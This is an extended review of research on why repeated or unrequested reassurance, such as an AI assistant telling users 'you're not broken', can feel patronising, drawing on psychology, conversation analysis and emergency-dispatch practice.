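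In 2007, Bolger and David Amarel tested the idea in three experiments with students who expected to give a speech. Another student, secretly working for the researchers, either advised the participant directly or expressed the same advice as a question to the experimenter. Direct advice either left participants' distress unchanged or increased it, while overheard advice reduced it. The results for emotional support were much weaker. Moll, Rees and Freeman point out in *Enacted support and golf-putting performance* that students who received emotional support, disguised or not, were about as distressed as those who received no support. The best-known evidence against open support is therefore mainly about advice, which limits what we can conclude from it about reassurance.

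The visible version of the 2007 script may also have conveyed a poor opinion of the participant. Kirsch and Lehman (2015), in *Comparing Visible and Invisible Social Support*, tried to separate the effect of visibility from the effect of that opinion. They divided 73 women who were preparing a speech into four groups, which received no support, invisible support, the original visible support, or visible support without the negative judgement. Blood pressure and heart rate rose less in the women who received invisible support or the revised visible support than in the other two groups, and these two kinds of support seemed to work about equally well.

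This is the most direct evidence that a low opinion, rather than visible help itself, causes the trouble. But the groups were small, and none of the types of support changed how much negative emotion the women reported, so in that respect the experiment did not reproduce the 2007 result.

Other studies have not found that unnoticed, or "invisible", support reliably helps. In *Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment*, invisible support had no overall association with depression, and women whose partners gave more of it had more depressive symptoms. It is also hard to measure. *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management* notes that most researchers count support as invisible when one partner reports giving it and the other does not report receiving any. This could happen because the partner helped tactfully or because they exaggerated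 how much they helped.

In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) used the same kind of mismatch but also measured the quality of the support, which they called responsiveness. They asked 67 couples to fill in a questionnaire every night for two weeks. When people had told their partner about a problem, they rated how much the partner had understood them, valued their abilities and opinions, and made them feel cared for. The partner rated how hard they had tried to do these things.

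The table compares days with support to days when neither partner reported that a problem had been shared. Only problems from outside the relationship, such as trouble at work, counted. On the "noticed" days only the recipient reported support, and on the "unnoticed" days only the partner did. Both outcomes use five-point scales.

| Support that day | Change in sadness | Change in feeling connected |
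|---|---|---|
| Noticed, and responsive according to the recipient | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Noticed, but unresponsive according to the recipient | +0.28 | −0.48 |
| Unnoticed, and responsive according to the partner | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Unnoticed, and unresponsive according to the partner | +0.14 | −0.23 |

Open support brought couples closer when it was responsive, and support of either kind was associated with worse outcomes when it was not. Using this result to explain insult is slightly circular, because the responsiveness score partly measures whether recipients felt that their partner valued their abilities, so anyone who felt belittled would automatically give a lower score. The result does show that people can notice support without finding it unpleasant.

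### When people welcome open comfort

Girme et al. (2013) examined who benefits from open emotional support, including reassurance and affection. They filmed 61 couples as each partner talked for five minutes about something they wanted to change in themselves. Trained observers rated how much of this support the other partner gave. After each discussion, the person who wanted to change reported how distressed they had been and how much the discussion had helped.

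Among people who were more distressed than average, each extra point of open support on the seven-point scale was associated with a 0.32-point rise in how successful they thought the discussion was, compared with a 0.28-point fall among people who were less distressed than average. The calmer people found the conversation less useful, but did not think their partners were any less supportive. Similarly, a user who asks for information and receives comfort might accept that the assistant meant well but still feel it had wasted their time. The study did not measure whether anybody felt patronised.

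The observers also rated subtler support, such as reassuring a partner by describing how somebody else had coped with a similar difficulty. People who received more of it felt no more or less supported at the time, but they reported more progress towards their goal over the following year. The researchers did not assign couples to different kinds of support, so partners who gave subtler support may have helped in other ways too.

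Direct encouragement worked better than indirect encouragement in the golf experiment by Moll and colleagues. They told 105 novices that they would compete for prize money by putting ten balls at a target three metres away. Just before they started, a young man who appeared to be another participant offered encouragement, advice or no support. He addressed the encouragement or advice either to the novice or to the experimenter. Novices who were encouraged directly putted closer to the target than those who received no support, by almost one standard deviation, which is a large difference. Encouragement addressed to the experimenter was no better than no support. With advice, only the indirect version clearly beat no support.

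Some older people like elderspeak too. In the study by Friedland and colleagues, the one patient who preferred it said it was comfortable because they trusted the nurse. Another thought a nurse could say "my dear" after a long acquaintance "but not at the beginning". Several pointed to trust or local custom. García also cites research in which older listeners found exaggerated intonation supportive.

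### Requests, standing and grounds for concern

Comforting somebody who asked for it reveals little about the speaker's opinion of them, because they have already shown that they are worried. Unrequested comfort relies on a guess that the listener needs it, which can be unflattering. Requested comfort still needs care. Maisel and Gable found that when people told their partner about a problem, an unresponsive reply went with more sadness and less closeness.

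The relative standing of the two people matters because someone who offers comfort can seem to claim authority. The man who encouraged the novice golfers looked like another student taking the same test. A nurse has more power, since a patient may depend on the nurse for medicine or help with washing, and an overfamiliar manner can make that inequality more obvious. Moll and colleagues mention an argument that encouragement puts more pressure on people when it comes from an expert, while expert advice is less likely to undermine them. If so, a knowledgeable assistant should be safer giving advice than encouragement.

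Unrequested comfort can be acceptable when there is good reason for concern. A friend who sees somebody crying doesn't need an invitation to comfort them. In the study by Girme et al., open support helped only the people who were distressed. An assistant usually has to judge distress from a few typed words, without seeing a face or hearing a voice. Some of the ChatGPT users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* worried that the model could not tell sarcasm from a real psychological crisis.

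Under these conditions, a phrase can also become more or less acceptable over time. A nurse can earn the right to say "my dear" by getting to know a patient. An assistant that remembers a user's history might earn a similar right, but one that forgets each conversation doesn't get to know the user, however often it offers comfort.

### Can a machine look down on anybody?

An insult normally hurts because someone has a low opinion of the listener and might act on it or share it. A user who thinks a language model has no opinions could dismiss "you're not broken" as meaningless. We could then learn little about assistants from the studies of nurses, teachers and spouses.

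In a 2006 experiment, Punya Mishra replaced Meyer's teacher with a computer that praised or blamed people for their performance on easy and difficult tasks. Participants responded emotionally to the feedback but mostly took it at face value, and did not look for a hidden opinion of them as people do with a human teacher. This suggests that praise from a machine may be less likely to backfire. But the computer gave simple feedback on a test, while current assistants hold long conversations and adapt their replies to what the user writes, which gives users more reason to look for a judgement behind the words.

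More recent evidence shows that people differ in how they regard comfort from an AI. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people to write about a stressful experience, then used GPT-4o to rewrite each account in more constructive terms. The tool was meant to turn thoughts like "I failed" into "I am learning". Most participants felt less negative afterwards, but they also found the new version less authentic and less their own.

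Some participants saw the AI as a mirror that confirmed their feelings. Others saw it as another version of themselves, which could motivate or alienate them, or as an outsider whose advice needed scrutiny. One participant called the tool patronizing, while another did not care what an AI thought. People who see the AI as an outsider seem the most likely to react as they would to a condescending person, although the study was too small to test this. Nearly all the participants were graduate students, none reported a current mental health diagnosis, and they tried the tool in 2024. People in greater distress, or people used to newer assistants, might respond differently.

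Users can have good reason to object even if they are sure the assistant has no opinion of them. An assistant that treats someone as fragile may give them a vaguer answer, leave out bad news or make them sit through a calming exercise. These are practical consequences of being given a lower standing. Users may also blame the company that trained the assistant, because people there do have opinions and chose how it should speak to customers.

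## What does a listener infer when the same reassurance comes again?

The readers who wondered whether John usually pays the cashier saw the remark about him only once. A user who has heard "you're not broken" four times has more evidence, because they can remember when the assistant said it before and what they had written each time. There are at least three accounts of what the user might conclude.

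On the fragility account, each repetition gives the listener more reason to believe that the speaker sees them as fragile, so the insult should grow every time. A colleague who asks "are you sure you're all right?" once is showing ordinary concern, but asking a fourth time in the same afternoon suggests that the colleague has noticed something.

On the template account, the listener infers from the repetition that the speaker says this to everyone and isn't listening. The phrase then reveals no opinion of this listener in particular, which removes one insult. But not being listened to may be another, since people who describe a difficulty usually want somebody to take in what they said.

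According to the fading account, listeners come to ignore a repeated reassurance, much as commuters ignore the safety announcement on a train they take every day, so it neither comforts nor offends them.

A listener need not stick to one of these, and a short calculation shows how somebody could sensibly move from one to another.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise beliefs given new evidence. The listener multiplies how much they already believed each possible explanation by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The numbers in this example are only illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

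Suppose a user starts out 90% sure that the assistant is ordinarily courteous. They give a 5% chance each to the possibilities that it thinks they are fragile and that it follows a template, saying the same thing to everyone. On a turn when the user has expressed no worry, a courteous assistant offers reassurance with probability 0.1, one that thinks the user is fragile with probability 0.6, and one that follows a template with probability 0.9.

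When the first reassurance arrives, the three products are:

- courtesy: 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.090
- "thinks I am fragile": 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.030
- "says it to everyone": 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045

The products add up to 0.165, and dividing each by this sum gives the user's new beliefs. The user starts from these beliefs when the next reassurance comes.

| Reassurances so far | Courtesy | "Thinks I am fragile" | "Says it to everyone" |
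|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| One | 54.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Two | 13.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Three | 1.9% | 22.4% | 75.7% |
| Five | under 0.1% | 11.6% | 88.3% |

A listener suspects condescension most strongly after the second reassurance. After that, they increasingly suspect that the assistant is following a template, and by the fifth reassurance they suspect condescension less than they did after the first. An assistant that thinks the user is fragile is six times as likely to give a reassurance as a courteous one, but only two-thirds as likely as one following a template. Each repetition therefore makes condescension more plausible relative to courtesy but less plausible relative to a template.

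The result is different if the user never considers that the reassurance might be a template. If the user starts with 95% belief in courtesy and 5% in fragility, the belief in fragility rises to 24% after one reassurance, 66% after two and 92% after three. The fragility account may therefore describe comfort from a friend better than comfort from an assistant, because few people suspect a friend of saying the same thing to everybody.

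Users who have seen the memes about "you're not broken", by contrast, start out suspecting a template. If they give a template 50%, courtesy 45% and fragility 5%, a single reassurance raises the probability of a template to about 86% and that of fragility only to 5.7%. Recognising the phrase from a meme could therefore keep users from taking it personally.

A user can become more annoyed even as they suspect less condescension. The combined chance that the assistant either thinks them fragile or isn't listening rises from 45.5% after one reassurance to 98.1% after three. Someone who resents both would have more reason to be annoyed each time, though their complaint would shift from condescension to inattention. The calculation also assumes that only one of the two beliefs can be true, but both can be. If a company trained its assistant to treat every user as fragile, the reassurance would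 be both a template and condescending.

This applies to neutral turns. If the user has just written "I feel broken", all three kinds of assistant would probably offer comfort, perhaps with a probability of 0.9 each, so the user's beliefs don't change however often this happens. In the example, repetition is harmful only because the reassurance keeps failing to fit, so the calculation supports poor fit as an explanation at least as much as frequency.

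### When one reassurance makes the next more likely

The example assumes that, for any given kind of assistant, the chance of reassurance on a neutral turn doesn't depend on whether it has offered reassurance before. This is doubtful for a language model, whose earlier answers are part of the input for each new one, because it may copy a phrase from them. In the extreme case, any assistant that has used the phrase once will go on using it. A user who knew this would learn nothing from the second and third reassurances. In milder cases, three reassurances provide more evidence than one, but less than three independent ones would.

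Among people the opposite may be true, because a courteous person who has already comforted a friend tends to avoid saying the same thing again. If a courteous speaker who has given one reassurance gives a second only one time in fifty, the listener's probability that the speaker is courteous is 3% after two reassurances, compared with 13.3% in the table. If courteous people also avoid repeating comfort that suits the situation, even a fitting second reassurance could count against the speaker. This is the clearest way repetition itself could do harm.

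Turns without reassurance are also evidence. If a neutral turn follows two reassurances, the belief in a template falls from 60% to about 21%, while the belief in fragility rises from 27% to 37%. An assistant that comforts the user only occasionally seems more likely to be choosing when to do so. A developer who removed half the reassurances at random could therefore make the rest seem more personal.

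### Listeners who stop looking for a reason

The template account requires listeners to notice a speaker's habits and infer less from them. Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, tested this with descriptions of household objects. Someone who hears "Pick up the tall cup" usually infers that there is also a short cup, since otherwise "the cup" would be enough. Eye-tracking can detect this inference, because people's eyes settle on the tall cup sooner when a short one is nearby.

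Fifteen people in the experiment heard a speaker who gave fairly normal instructions, and they drew the usual inference. Another sixteen heard a speaker who added a needless description in 197 of the 234 cases where a plain noun would have been enough. These listeners showed no sign of the inference, although they responded to the literal meaning of words like "tall" just as quickly. They were still listening to the speaker, contrary to what the fading account would suggest, but they no longer treated the extra word as a clue.

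However, the listeners had other reasons to find this speaker odd. The researchers had told all sixteen of them that the speaker had an "impairment that caused language and social problems". The speaker also misnamed objects, calling a toothbrush a hairbrush, for example, and sometimes asked listeners to move things to places that did not exist. Afterwards, listeners often mentioned these mistakes but rarely if ever the needless adjectives. When Grodner and Sedivy removed the explicit signs of a problem in a follow-up experiment, over-describing alone did not stop listeners from drawing the inference.

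Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, also found that a speaker's habit of over-describing things was enough to stop listeners from making the usual inference. They told 24 students nothing about an impairment, but the speaker over-described things in 24 of the 32 filler instructions, as in "Click on the small, pretty doll" when there was only one doll. These students did not make the inference, and neither did a group that had been warned about an impairment.

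The effect seems to have been there from the first test item, after the students had heard nine or ten needless descriptions. Gardner and colleagues looked at this only after collecting the data, so the number is a rough guide. The eight remaining filler instructions left out a necessary detail or named the wrong object, so this experiment didn't isolate over-describing either.

Listeners' behaviour was much harder to change in *Information Integration in Modulation of Pragmatic Inferences During Online Language Comprehension* (Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt, 2019). Twelve odd descriptions in a training phase had no effect on the test that followed. In a longer experiment, 64 students each heard 300 instructions. For those assigned to the unreliable speaker, 93% of the instructions gave too much or too little detail. These students' inference weakened but did not disappear.

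The effect was, if anything, larger in the first half of that session, so Ryskin and colleagues think the high proportion of odd instructions mattered more than the total. In the experiments with twelve training items, only 36% of the unreliable speaker's instructions were odd. If the same is true of reassurance, a user who reads "you're not broken" in nine answers out of ten will recognise a habit sooner than a user who reads it the same number of times across hundreds of answers.

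People also read more into a remark when the speaker rarely says anything. In *Why are you telling me this?*, participants read trivial remarks that a schoolgirl called Suzy made to her father, such as "I saw that the library walls are blue", and judged whether things had been the same or different a few months earlier. About half of the 192 participants had read that Suzy "isn't normally very chatty", and they were more likely than the others to infer that something had changed. Similarly, comfort could worry a user more if it comes from an assistant that rarely offers it.

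Gardner and colleagues suggest that listeners may look for the cause of a habit as well as count how often it occurs. Someone who hears an odd pronunciation may attribute it to the speaker's accent and expect to hear it again, or to a pen in the speaker's mouth and expect it to stop. A user might similarly decide that a safety rule makes the assistant say "take a breath" and give it no more thought.

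Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review evidence that listeners make allowances for speakers whose command of the language seems limited. For example, people thought the sentence "some people have noses with two nostrils" made more sense when they believed a non-native speaker had written it. Users may make fewer allowances for an assistant that writes fluently, and may believe for longer that it chose its words for a reason.

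These experiments make the template account plausible, but their results differ on how much evidence listeners need. They also concern descriptions of cups and dolls, where a needless "tall" implies nothing about the listener. People may find it harder to stop wondering about a remark about their own sanity.

### What happens when people hear a message five times

Research on persuasion has varied the number of repetitions more directly. In 1979, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played 193 students a well-argued message in favour of more funding for their university. Some students heard that tuition fees would not go up, and others that fees would rise by $70 a quarter. Each student heard the message one, three or five times, rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and wrote down what they had been thinking.

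Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell, according to *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a summary of the study. The number of arguments the students remembered was almost unrelated to how far they changed their minds. Cacioppo and Petty thought that moderate repetition gave the students more chance to appreciate the arguments. After too much repetition, students became bored or felt pushed, and started to think of objections. Psychologists call this resistance to pressure "reactance."

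Koch found a similar pattern in an experiment on repeated statements. Repetition made a statement more credible up to a point. After that, participants began to see the repetition as an attempt to persuade them, which led to reactance and made them trust the source less. By analogy, a user might find "you're not broken" more convincing the second time and suspect a motive by the sixth.

Garcia-Marques and Mackie presented a message about acid rain up to five times and found that people thought about it less analytically when it was familiar. Claypool and colleagues contrast this study with Cacioppo and Petty's explanation. The finding is closer to the fading account, although someone who stops examining a message may still be influenced by it.

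*How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time* provides the most direct evidence that repetition makes people angrier. People in the experiment saw advertisements about distracted driving over nearly two weeks. They showed more reactance than people who saw control messages, but no more fatigue. Their anger rose with each further exposure, while most of their other reactions did not change steadily.

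None of these messages was meant to comfort anyone. Cacioppo and Petty's students could find more in the arguments on a third hearing, but "you're not broken" contains hardly any argument, so repeating it may not increase agreement at first. Everyone in a given condition also heard the same message, so a fifth hearing could not suggest that the speaker doubted a particular student. The later fall in agreement still shows that people can turn against a repeated message without feeling looked down on.

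### Apologies from a robot that keeps making mistakes

An apology is closer to reassurance than an advertisement is, because it is addressed to one person and meant to change how they feel. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert asked 240 people to work with a robot that made three mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained what had happened or promised to do better. According to the University of Michigan's *Robot*, none of these strategies had fully restored people's trust after the third mistake.

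*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that when a robot made repeated mistakes, its apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and its denials worked worst. The lasting damage was to people's view of the robot's ability and integrity. A user whom an assistant has reassured too often might likewise believe that it means well but doubt that it understands them.

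In a similar experiment with 100 people, *Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) found that the success of a repair also depended partly on the person's general attitude to robots. How much this attitude mattered changed from one mistake to the next.

The robot apologised more often only because it failed more often, so these experiments can't show whether repeated apologies do harm on their own. *When Robots Say No* (2025) adds that people may not have had time to regain their trust before the next mistake. To isolate the effect of the apologies, researchers would need robots that make the same three mistakes but apologise a different number of times. The complaints about ChatGPT have the same problem, because its mistakes also annoyed some of the users who complained.

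Promises carry an extra risk because another failure breaks them. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) notes that promises may backfire when a robot keeps failing. ChatGPT's promise to the forum writer carried the same risk, since one more "you're not crazy" would have broken it.

### Why new wording may not help

Varying the assistant's wording helps if users are tired of a particular phrase, as the forum writer was. But a listener may instead keep track of the discourse move, which is what a stretch of talk does for them, such as validating, advising or asking. Someone who reads "you're not broken", then "there's nothing wrong with you" and later "go easy on yourself" may count three reassurances. The probabilities in the worked example were for reassurance in any words, so paraphrasing would not change the table.

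Paraphrasing the reassurance could even make it seem more personal to a user who expects a template to have fixed wording. Suppose the user's second reassurance is worded differently from the first. Courteous assistants and those that think the user is fragile change the wording half the time, so their chances of giving a reworded reassurance are 0.05 and 0.3, respectively. An assistant with a template rarely changes the wording, so its chance is 0.1. The user's belief that the assistant thinks they are fragile then rises to 50%. If the second reassurance had repeated the first word for word, that belief would have stayed at about 18%, and the belief in a template would have risen to 73%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how an exact repeat can be easier to excuse than a paraphrase, because the user can attribute it to a template.

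Little direct evidence shows whether listeners track what a speaker is doing or the exact words used. In Grodner and Sedivy's follow-up experiment, one speaker put the needless detail after the noun, as in "the cup that's tall", before listeners heard test instructions with the usual word order. Neither this speaker nor one who kept saying "the tall cup" clearly reduced the inference, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two listeners track.

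Ryskin and colleagues point out that their listeners may have learned about the words "big" and "small" rather than about the speaker. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the discounting spreads to other things the same speaker says. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, examined whether listeners generalise this way from one talker's use of adjectives. According to Ryskin and colleagues, needless detail was less likely than missing detail to change what listeners expected of a talker, perhaps because people hear needless detail so often. Users may therefore be slow to connect differently worded reassurances.

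If they do make the connection, the assistant would have to do more than reword the reassurance. It could give a contingent response, one that would have been different if the user had said something else. "You've been on six dates since March, so you're hardly hiding from people" would make no sense to most other users, so it is hard to mistake for a template. But a user who had asked only about the city's dating scene might still wonder why the assistant thought they needed to hear it.

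## How do people in recorded conversations respond to repeated reassurance?

The experiments with cups and dolls show what listeners can infer from a speaker's habits, but the participants weren't upset. Conversation analysis examines how people respond to each other's remarks in everyday life, including when they are in trouble. Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed the method in sociology in the 1960s. Goodwin and Heritage (1990) explain in *Conversation Analysis* that it tries to describe the rules and procedures that make orderly conversation possible.

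Analysts record real conversations and transcribe them, timing silences to a tenth of a second and noting breaths, sniffs, overlapping speech and half-finished words. They then collect and compare passages where the same thing seems to happen. Clift and Mandelbaum (2024), in *Discovering a Candidate Phenomenon*, trace the approach to Sacks's "unmotivated looking", going through recordings without deciding beforehand what to find. This gives some protection against bias here, since anyone looking for insulting reassurance could easily hear it everywhere.

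### The next turn as evidence

Analysts look at how the next speaker treated an utterance and try not to decide for themselves what it meant. If someone says "it's cold in here", a listener who shuts the window has treated the remark as a request, while one who answers "yes, isn't it?" has treated it as small talk, and the first speaker can still correct them in the next turn.

The same test applies to "you're not overreacting". A listener who replies "thanks, I needed to hear that" took it as comfort, while one who replies "I never thought I was" took it as a wrong guess. A reply like "Anyway, what should I do about the rent?" doesn't show how the listener took it, because a comforted or an irritated person could say it.

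In *A Practice for (Re-)Exiting a Sequence*, Schegloff argues that what a piece of talk does always depends on its position in a turn, in a sequence of turns and in the whole conversation. A reassurance in the first line of an answer may therefore do something different from the same reassurance at the eighth point.

A reply in a recorded conversation shows how somebody treated a remark in public, and a polite "thanks" can hide a good deal of annoyance. Analysts also work from small collections, usually built from cases of the thing they are studying, so they cannot tell how often it happens. *Paths of Resistance* partly addresses the first problem. It examines 48 transcripts of college students discussing a problem with a friend, chosen because the people who received advice had rated it as less satisfying than others in a larger study did. The analysts therefore knew from the ratings that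 these people were less satisfied, and could look for signs of this in the talk. Because the conversations were chosen this way, they cannot show how often advice disappoints.

### "No no no"

Stivers (2004), in *"No no no" and other types of multiple sayings in social interaction*, found that when speakers repeat a word within a single turn, as in "no no no" or "alright alright alright", they are responding to the other person's whole course of action, not just the last remark. These replies convey that the other person has persisted unnecessarily and should stop. For example, a host might say "no" when a guest first offers to wash up, and "no no no" when the guest is already rolling up their sleeves.

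On this account, an assistant that wrote "no, no, no, you're not broken" would be treating the user's self-doubt as something that had gone on too long. That could suit a user who had apologised for themselves four times, but it would be odd as a reply to a first message, because the user has not persisted in anything. The old-fashioned "there, there" may work similarly, as a response to the crying as a whole and an invitation to stop, which could be why adults rarely say it to each other in earnest.

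Listeners can also use repetition against the person comforting them. A listener who answers a third suggestion to take a breath with "Okay okay okay" is telling the speaker that they have made their point. This reply is better evidence of annoyance than silence would be.

Stivers's finding does not cover repetition across turns. When a speaker reassures someone, hears the reply and then says the same thing again, the listener can conclude that the reply made no difference. This depends on whether the listener took in the first reassurance. Conversation analysts distinguish repeating something from saying it again as if for the first time. If two people start talking at once and one of them then says their sentence again, nobody hears it as nagging. On the telephone, a listener can miss a reassurance because of noise or panic. In a typed chat the earlier reassurance is still on the screen,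 so an assistant seldom has this reason to repeat it.

### How listeners receive a trouble

Jefferson spent two years studying how people tell each other their troubles in ordinary conversation. The listener is expected to take in what the other person is saying. Jefferson and her colleague John Lee observed that a listener who gives advice too soon turns the conversation into something like a visit to a service counter, where the trouble is a problem to solve and the person who has it is no longer the centre of attention.

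The person advised may also lose some standing. Shaw and Hepburn (2014), in *Managing the moral implications of advice in informal interaction*, studied telephone calls between mothers and their young adult daughters. Receiving advice implied that the daughter knew less than her mother and might even be at fault, so she could have reason to avoid it.

Many of the complaints about ChatGPT describe the reverse mistake, in which someone who wants practical help gets sympathy. The user who wanted to cook dinner was asking for help with a task, and ChatGPT responded as if they were telling it about a trouble. Both advice and sympathy can offend when one party misjudges which kind of conversation they are in, and a single reply is enough to cause offense.

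Jefferson also noticed that people often use an optimistic remark, such as "it'll sort itself out", to end talk about a trouble. They need to take some care in ending it, because many ordinary subjects would seem heartless straight afterwards. *On stepwise transition from talk about a trouble to inappropriately next-positioned matters* (Jefferson, 1984) examines how people gradually move away from a trouble.

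One of the recorded calls in Jefferson (2002), between co-workers Maggie and Sorrell, can illustrate the complaint that reassurance can come too early. Maggie had a momentary blackout and felt ill at a wedding reception they both attended, and the next morning she rang Sorrell to say she wouldn't be coming to work. If Sorrell had said at once, "Oh, I'm sure it's nothing," that would have offered to end the subject before Maggie had described what happened. After she had told the story and said what she planned to do about it, the same sentence would have been a natural way to finish.

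An early reassurance such as "You're doing great" may also prevent the listener from learning what the trouble is, because it gives the speaker little reason to go on. People often begin with a vague phrase, such as "I've had a bit of a week", and Jefferson found that whether the awkward details follow can depend on what the listener does next.

If optimistic remarks work as endings, then each time a speaker repeats one, they are trying again to close the subject, and a person who has not finished must reopen it. This is an inference from Jefferson's observations, but it suggests that repetition could annoy people even when the speaker clearly thinks well of them and they don't suspect the remark is a template.

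### How much a listener can claim to know

A sympathetic listener can also claim too much. People have a better right than anyone else to say what their own experiences were like, and John Heritage's *Territories of knowledge, territories of experience* (2011) treats this right as a kind of ownership. The listener needs to show some grasp of the experience without claiming to have had it. "That sounds exhausting" does this because "sounds" makes it clear that the listener is relying on what they were told. A listener who says "I know exactly how you feel" is claiming more, which may be acceptable only from somebody who has been through much the same thing.

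"You're not broken" contains no such admission. It is an unqualified statement about someone's inner life, made by an assistant that has read a few lines about it. The assistant also can't draw on its own experience of being lonely in San Francisco. Repeating the statement doesn't make it better supported unless the user has since said something relevant.

People whose work includes comforting strangers are careful about how they do it. In a collection of calls to a British child protection helpline, the caller cried in 14, about a tenth of the total. The trained social workers who answered these calls responded in two ways that were rare in calls without crying.

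Officers said "take your time" when they could hear from sobs, wet sniffs or a broken-off sentence that a caller was trying to speak and failing. This gave the caller permission to be slow. Officers also briefly described the caller's state, in words that showed they were going by what they had heard, along the lines of "it sounds as if this has really upset you". They tended to do this when a caller had stopped responding, for example to advice. Hepburn and Potter (2009) found that tag questions, such as "isn't it?", were also particularly common while callers were crying. "It's very hard, isn't it?" lets the caller agree with the description or correct it.

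The officers said "take your time" in response to something they had just heard, which distinguishes it from ChatGPT's similar "take a breath". A typed message arrives complete, and a user who has sent three clear sentences has shown no difficulty expressing themselves, so ChatGPT has no reason to tell them they can go slowly. It might have one if the same user's messages began to break off in the middle.

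The officers used at least one of these responses in ten of the 14 calls. The caller hung up in two of the other four, but two calls are too few to show that sympathy would have kept anyone on the line. The officers recorded only callers who consented, so some of the most distressed people may be missing from the collection. The recordings can show that a caller went on talking after "take your time", but not that they felt better.

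### "Calm down" on an emergency line

Reassuring people is much harder in emergency calls, because the call-taker needs facts quickly from somebody who may be terrified. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, a systematic review, found that callers are generally calm and cooperative. It describes a five-point scale for callers' emotional state, on which 4 means uncooperative, yelling or not listening, and 5 means hysterical and beyond control.

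Whalen and Zimmerman (1998) studied how staff at American 911 centres use the word "hysterical". They argue that staff apply it to conduct that the demands of the call make conspicuous. Weeping that would be unremarkable at a funeral becomes a problem when the call-taker needs an address. The word therefore partly describes the call-taker's difficulties. Similarly, "calm down" can mean little more than "answer my question", and a frightened caller may notice that it is said for the call-taker's benefit.

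Reassurance can also come with something useful. In one transcript, a man who had not known that his wife was pregnant tells the call-taker that he is looking at a baby. The call-taker says "Okay, calm down" and immediately asks whether the baby is crying or breathing. The question gives the man something to do and a reason to be calm enough to do it. When an AI assistant writes "Take a breath" before a dinner recipe, the phrase doesn't give the reader a task or a reason to calm down.

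Demands seem to be less effective than requests when a call-taker has to persuade a caller. *Managing Suicide Threats in Emergency Calls* (2024) analyses a single call in which a man said he was going to kill himself, and the call-taker tried to keep him talking and get him to put down his weapon. Interrupting him, or making demands instead of requests, worked less well. Angela Cora Garcia studied 24 emergency calls and describes how call-takers care for callers as part of handling the call.

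Callers to emergency lines often welcome early reassurance. According to the IAED Journal's *Verbal Tools for Dispatch*, many agencies tell callers at the outset that help is being sent, because otherwise callers interrupt the questions to ask, "Are you sending someone?" Whether reassurance comes too early or too late depends on the listener's own question, and at the start of the call, callers most want to know whether help is coming.

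### Saying the same thing again on purpose

Dispatchers also learn to repeat themselves word for word, which is the strongest counterexample to the claim that repetition offends. *Repetitive Persistence* (Darata, 2021), a continuing education article for dispatchers, explains the technique of the same name. The dispatcher asks the caller to do something and gives a reason the caller will care about, as in "Bob, I need you to listen very carefully so we can help your son." If Bob keeps shouting, the dispatcher repeats the request in exactly the same words, volume and tone, as often as necessary.

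Darata admits that repeating the same words feels unnatural. A parent whose child ignores a request to make the bed usually changes the threat, wording or tone with each attempt. But in Darata's account, a panicking caller hears any change as a sign that the dispatcher is unsure, and becomes more convinced that the situation is hopeless. Identical wording is supposed to make a distraught caller feel that somebody is in control, though it might make a calm user suspect a template.

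In *Setting the Tone*, Thalman (2014) reports that Michael Spath, who managed an emergency communications centre in California, found that repeatedly telling people help was on the way had "an almost magical calming effect". In one call, a woman whose elderly mother had almost stopped breathing kept shouting for an ambulance. Spath told her repeatedly that help was coming, and added that she could help her mother best by answering his questions. She calmed down briefly each time, then started shouting again when a question seemed irrelevant to her. He thought she either hadn't heard that help was on the way or was too frightened to remember it.

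So she may have heard the reassurance each time as if for the first time. It also addressed a doubt that many callers have. Thalman cites research by the dispatchers' professional body in which nearly half of 911 callers did not expect to get help automatically and thought they would have to argue for it. A caller who shouts "send help now!" has already expressed that doubt, so telling them that help is coming does not introduce it.

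Practitioners disagree about whether repeated reassurance works on hysterical callers. Darata recommends exact repetition as the most effective way to bring them back under control, and says fewer than 4% of callers are truly hysterical. Spath found that plain, repeated reassurance settled most people, but said hysterical people were an exception. The only caller he had met at the top of the scale was a mother who had apparently found her baby dead, and she only screamed in response to his repeated questions. Spath also varied his sentences, from "we are helping you" to "help is on the way", so his success with other callers doesn't support Darata's advice to repeat the exact words.

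*Responding To Reluctant Callers* (Anselmo, 2026) describes repetition making matters worse. Anselmo, who spent 16 years taking emergency calls in Florida and nine reviewing other people's, considers repetitive persistence a great strategy in general. But callers reluctant to answer questions often bristle at "I need you to answer these questions so I can send help", because they do not care what the dispatcher needs and the sentence seems to make help conditional on their answers. Anselmo suggests first saying that officers are on their way, then asking for details. The problem is the wording, so saying the sentence once would presumably cause some of the trouble, and repeating it would cause more.

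These accounts suggest that repeating a reassurance works when the listener has not yet absorbed it and it answers a worry they have expressed. Its subject probably matters too. "Help is on the way" is about an ambulance and reveals no opinion of the caller. Spath warned dispatchers against saying "Don't blame yourself, you didn't do anything wrong" because it might be false. Of the reassurances on his list, it is also the closest to "you're not broken", because it denies a fault that the caller may not have considered.

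Repeated reassurance can stop helping, even in emergency calls. In *Rudeness at 911*, Tracy and Tracy (1998) describe a man who called a second time on a busy Saturday night to ask why the police were taking so long, and ended up in a heated dispute with the operator. Somebody who has waited that long already knows that the police are supposed to be coming, so he would learn nothing about the delay from hearing it again.

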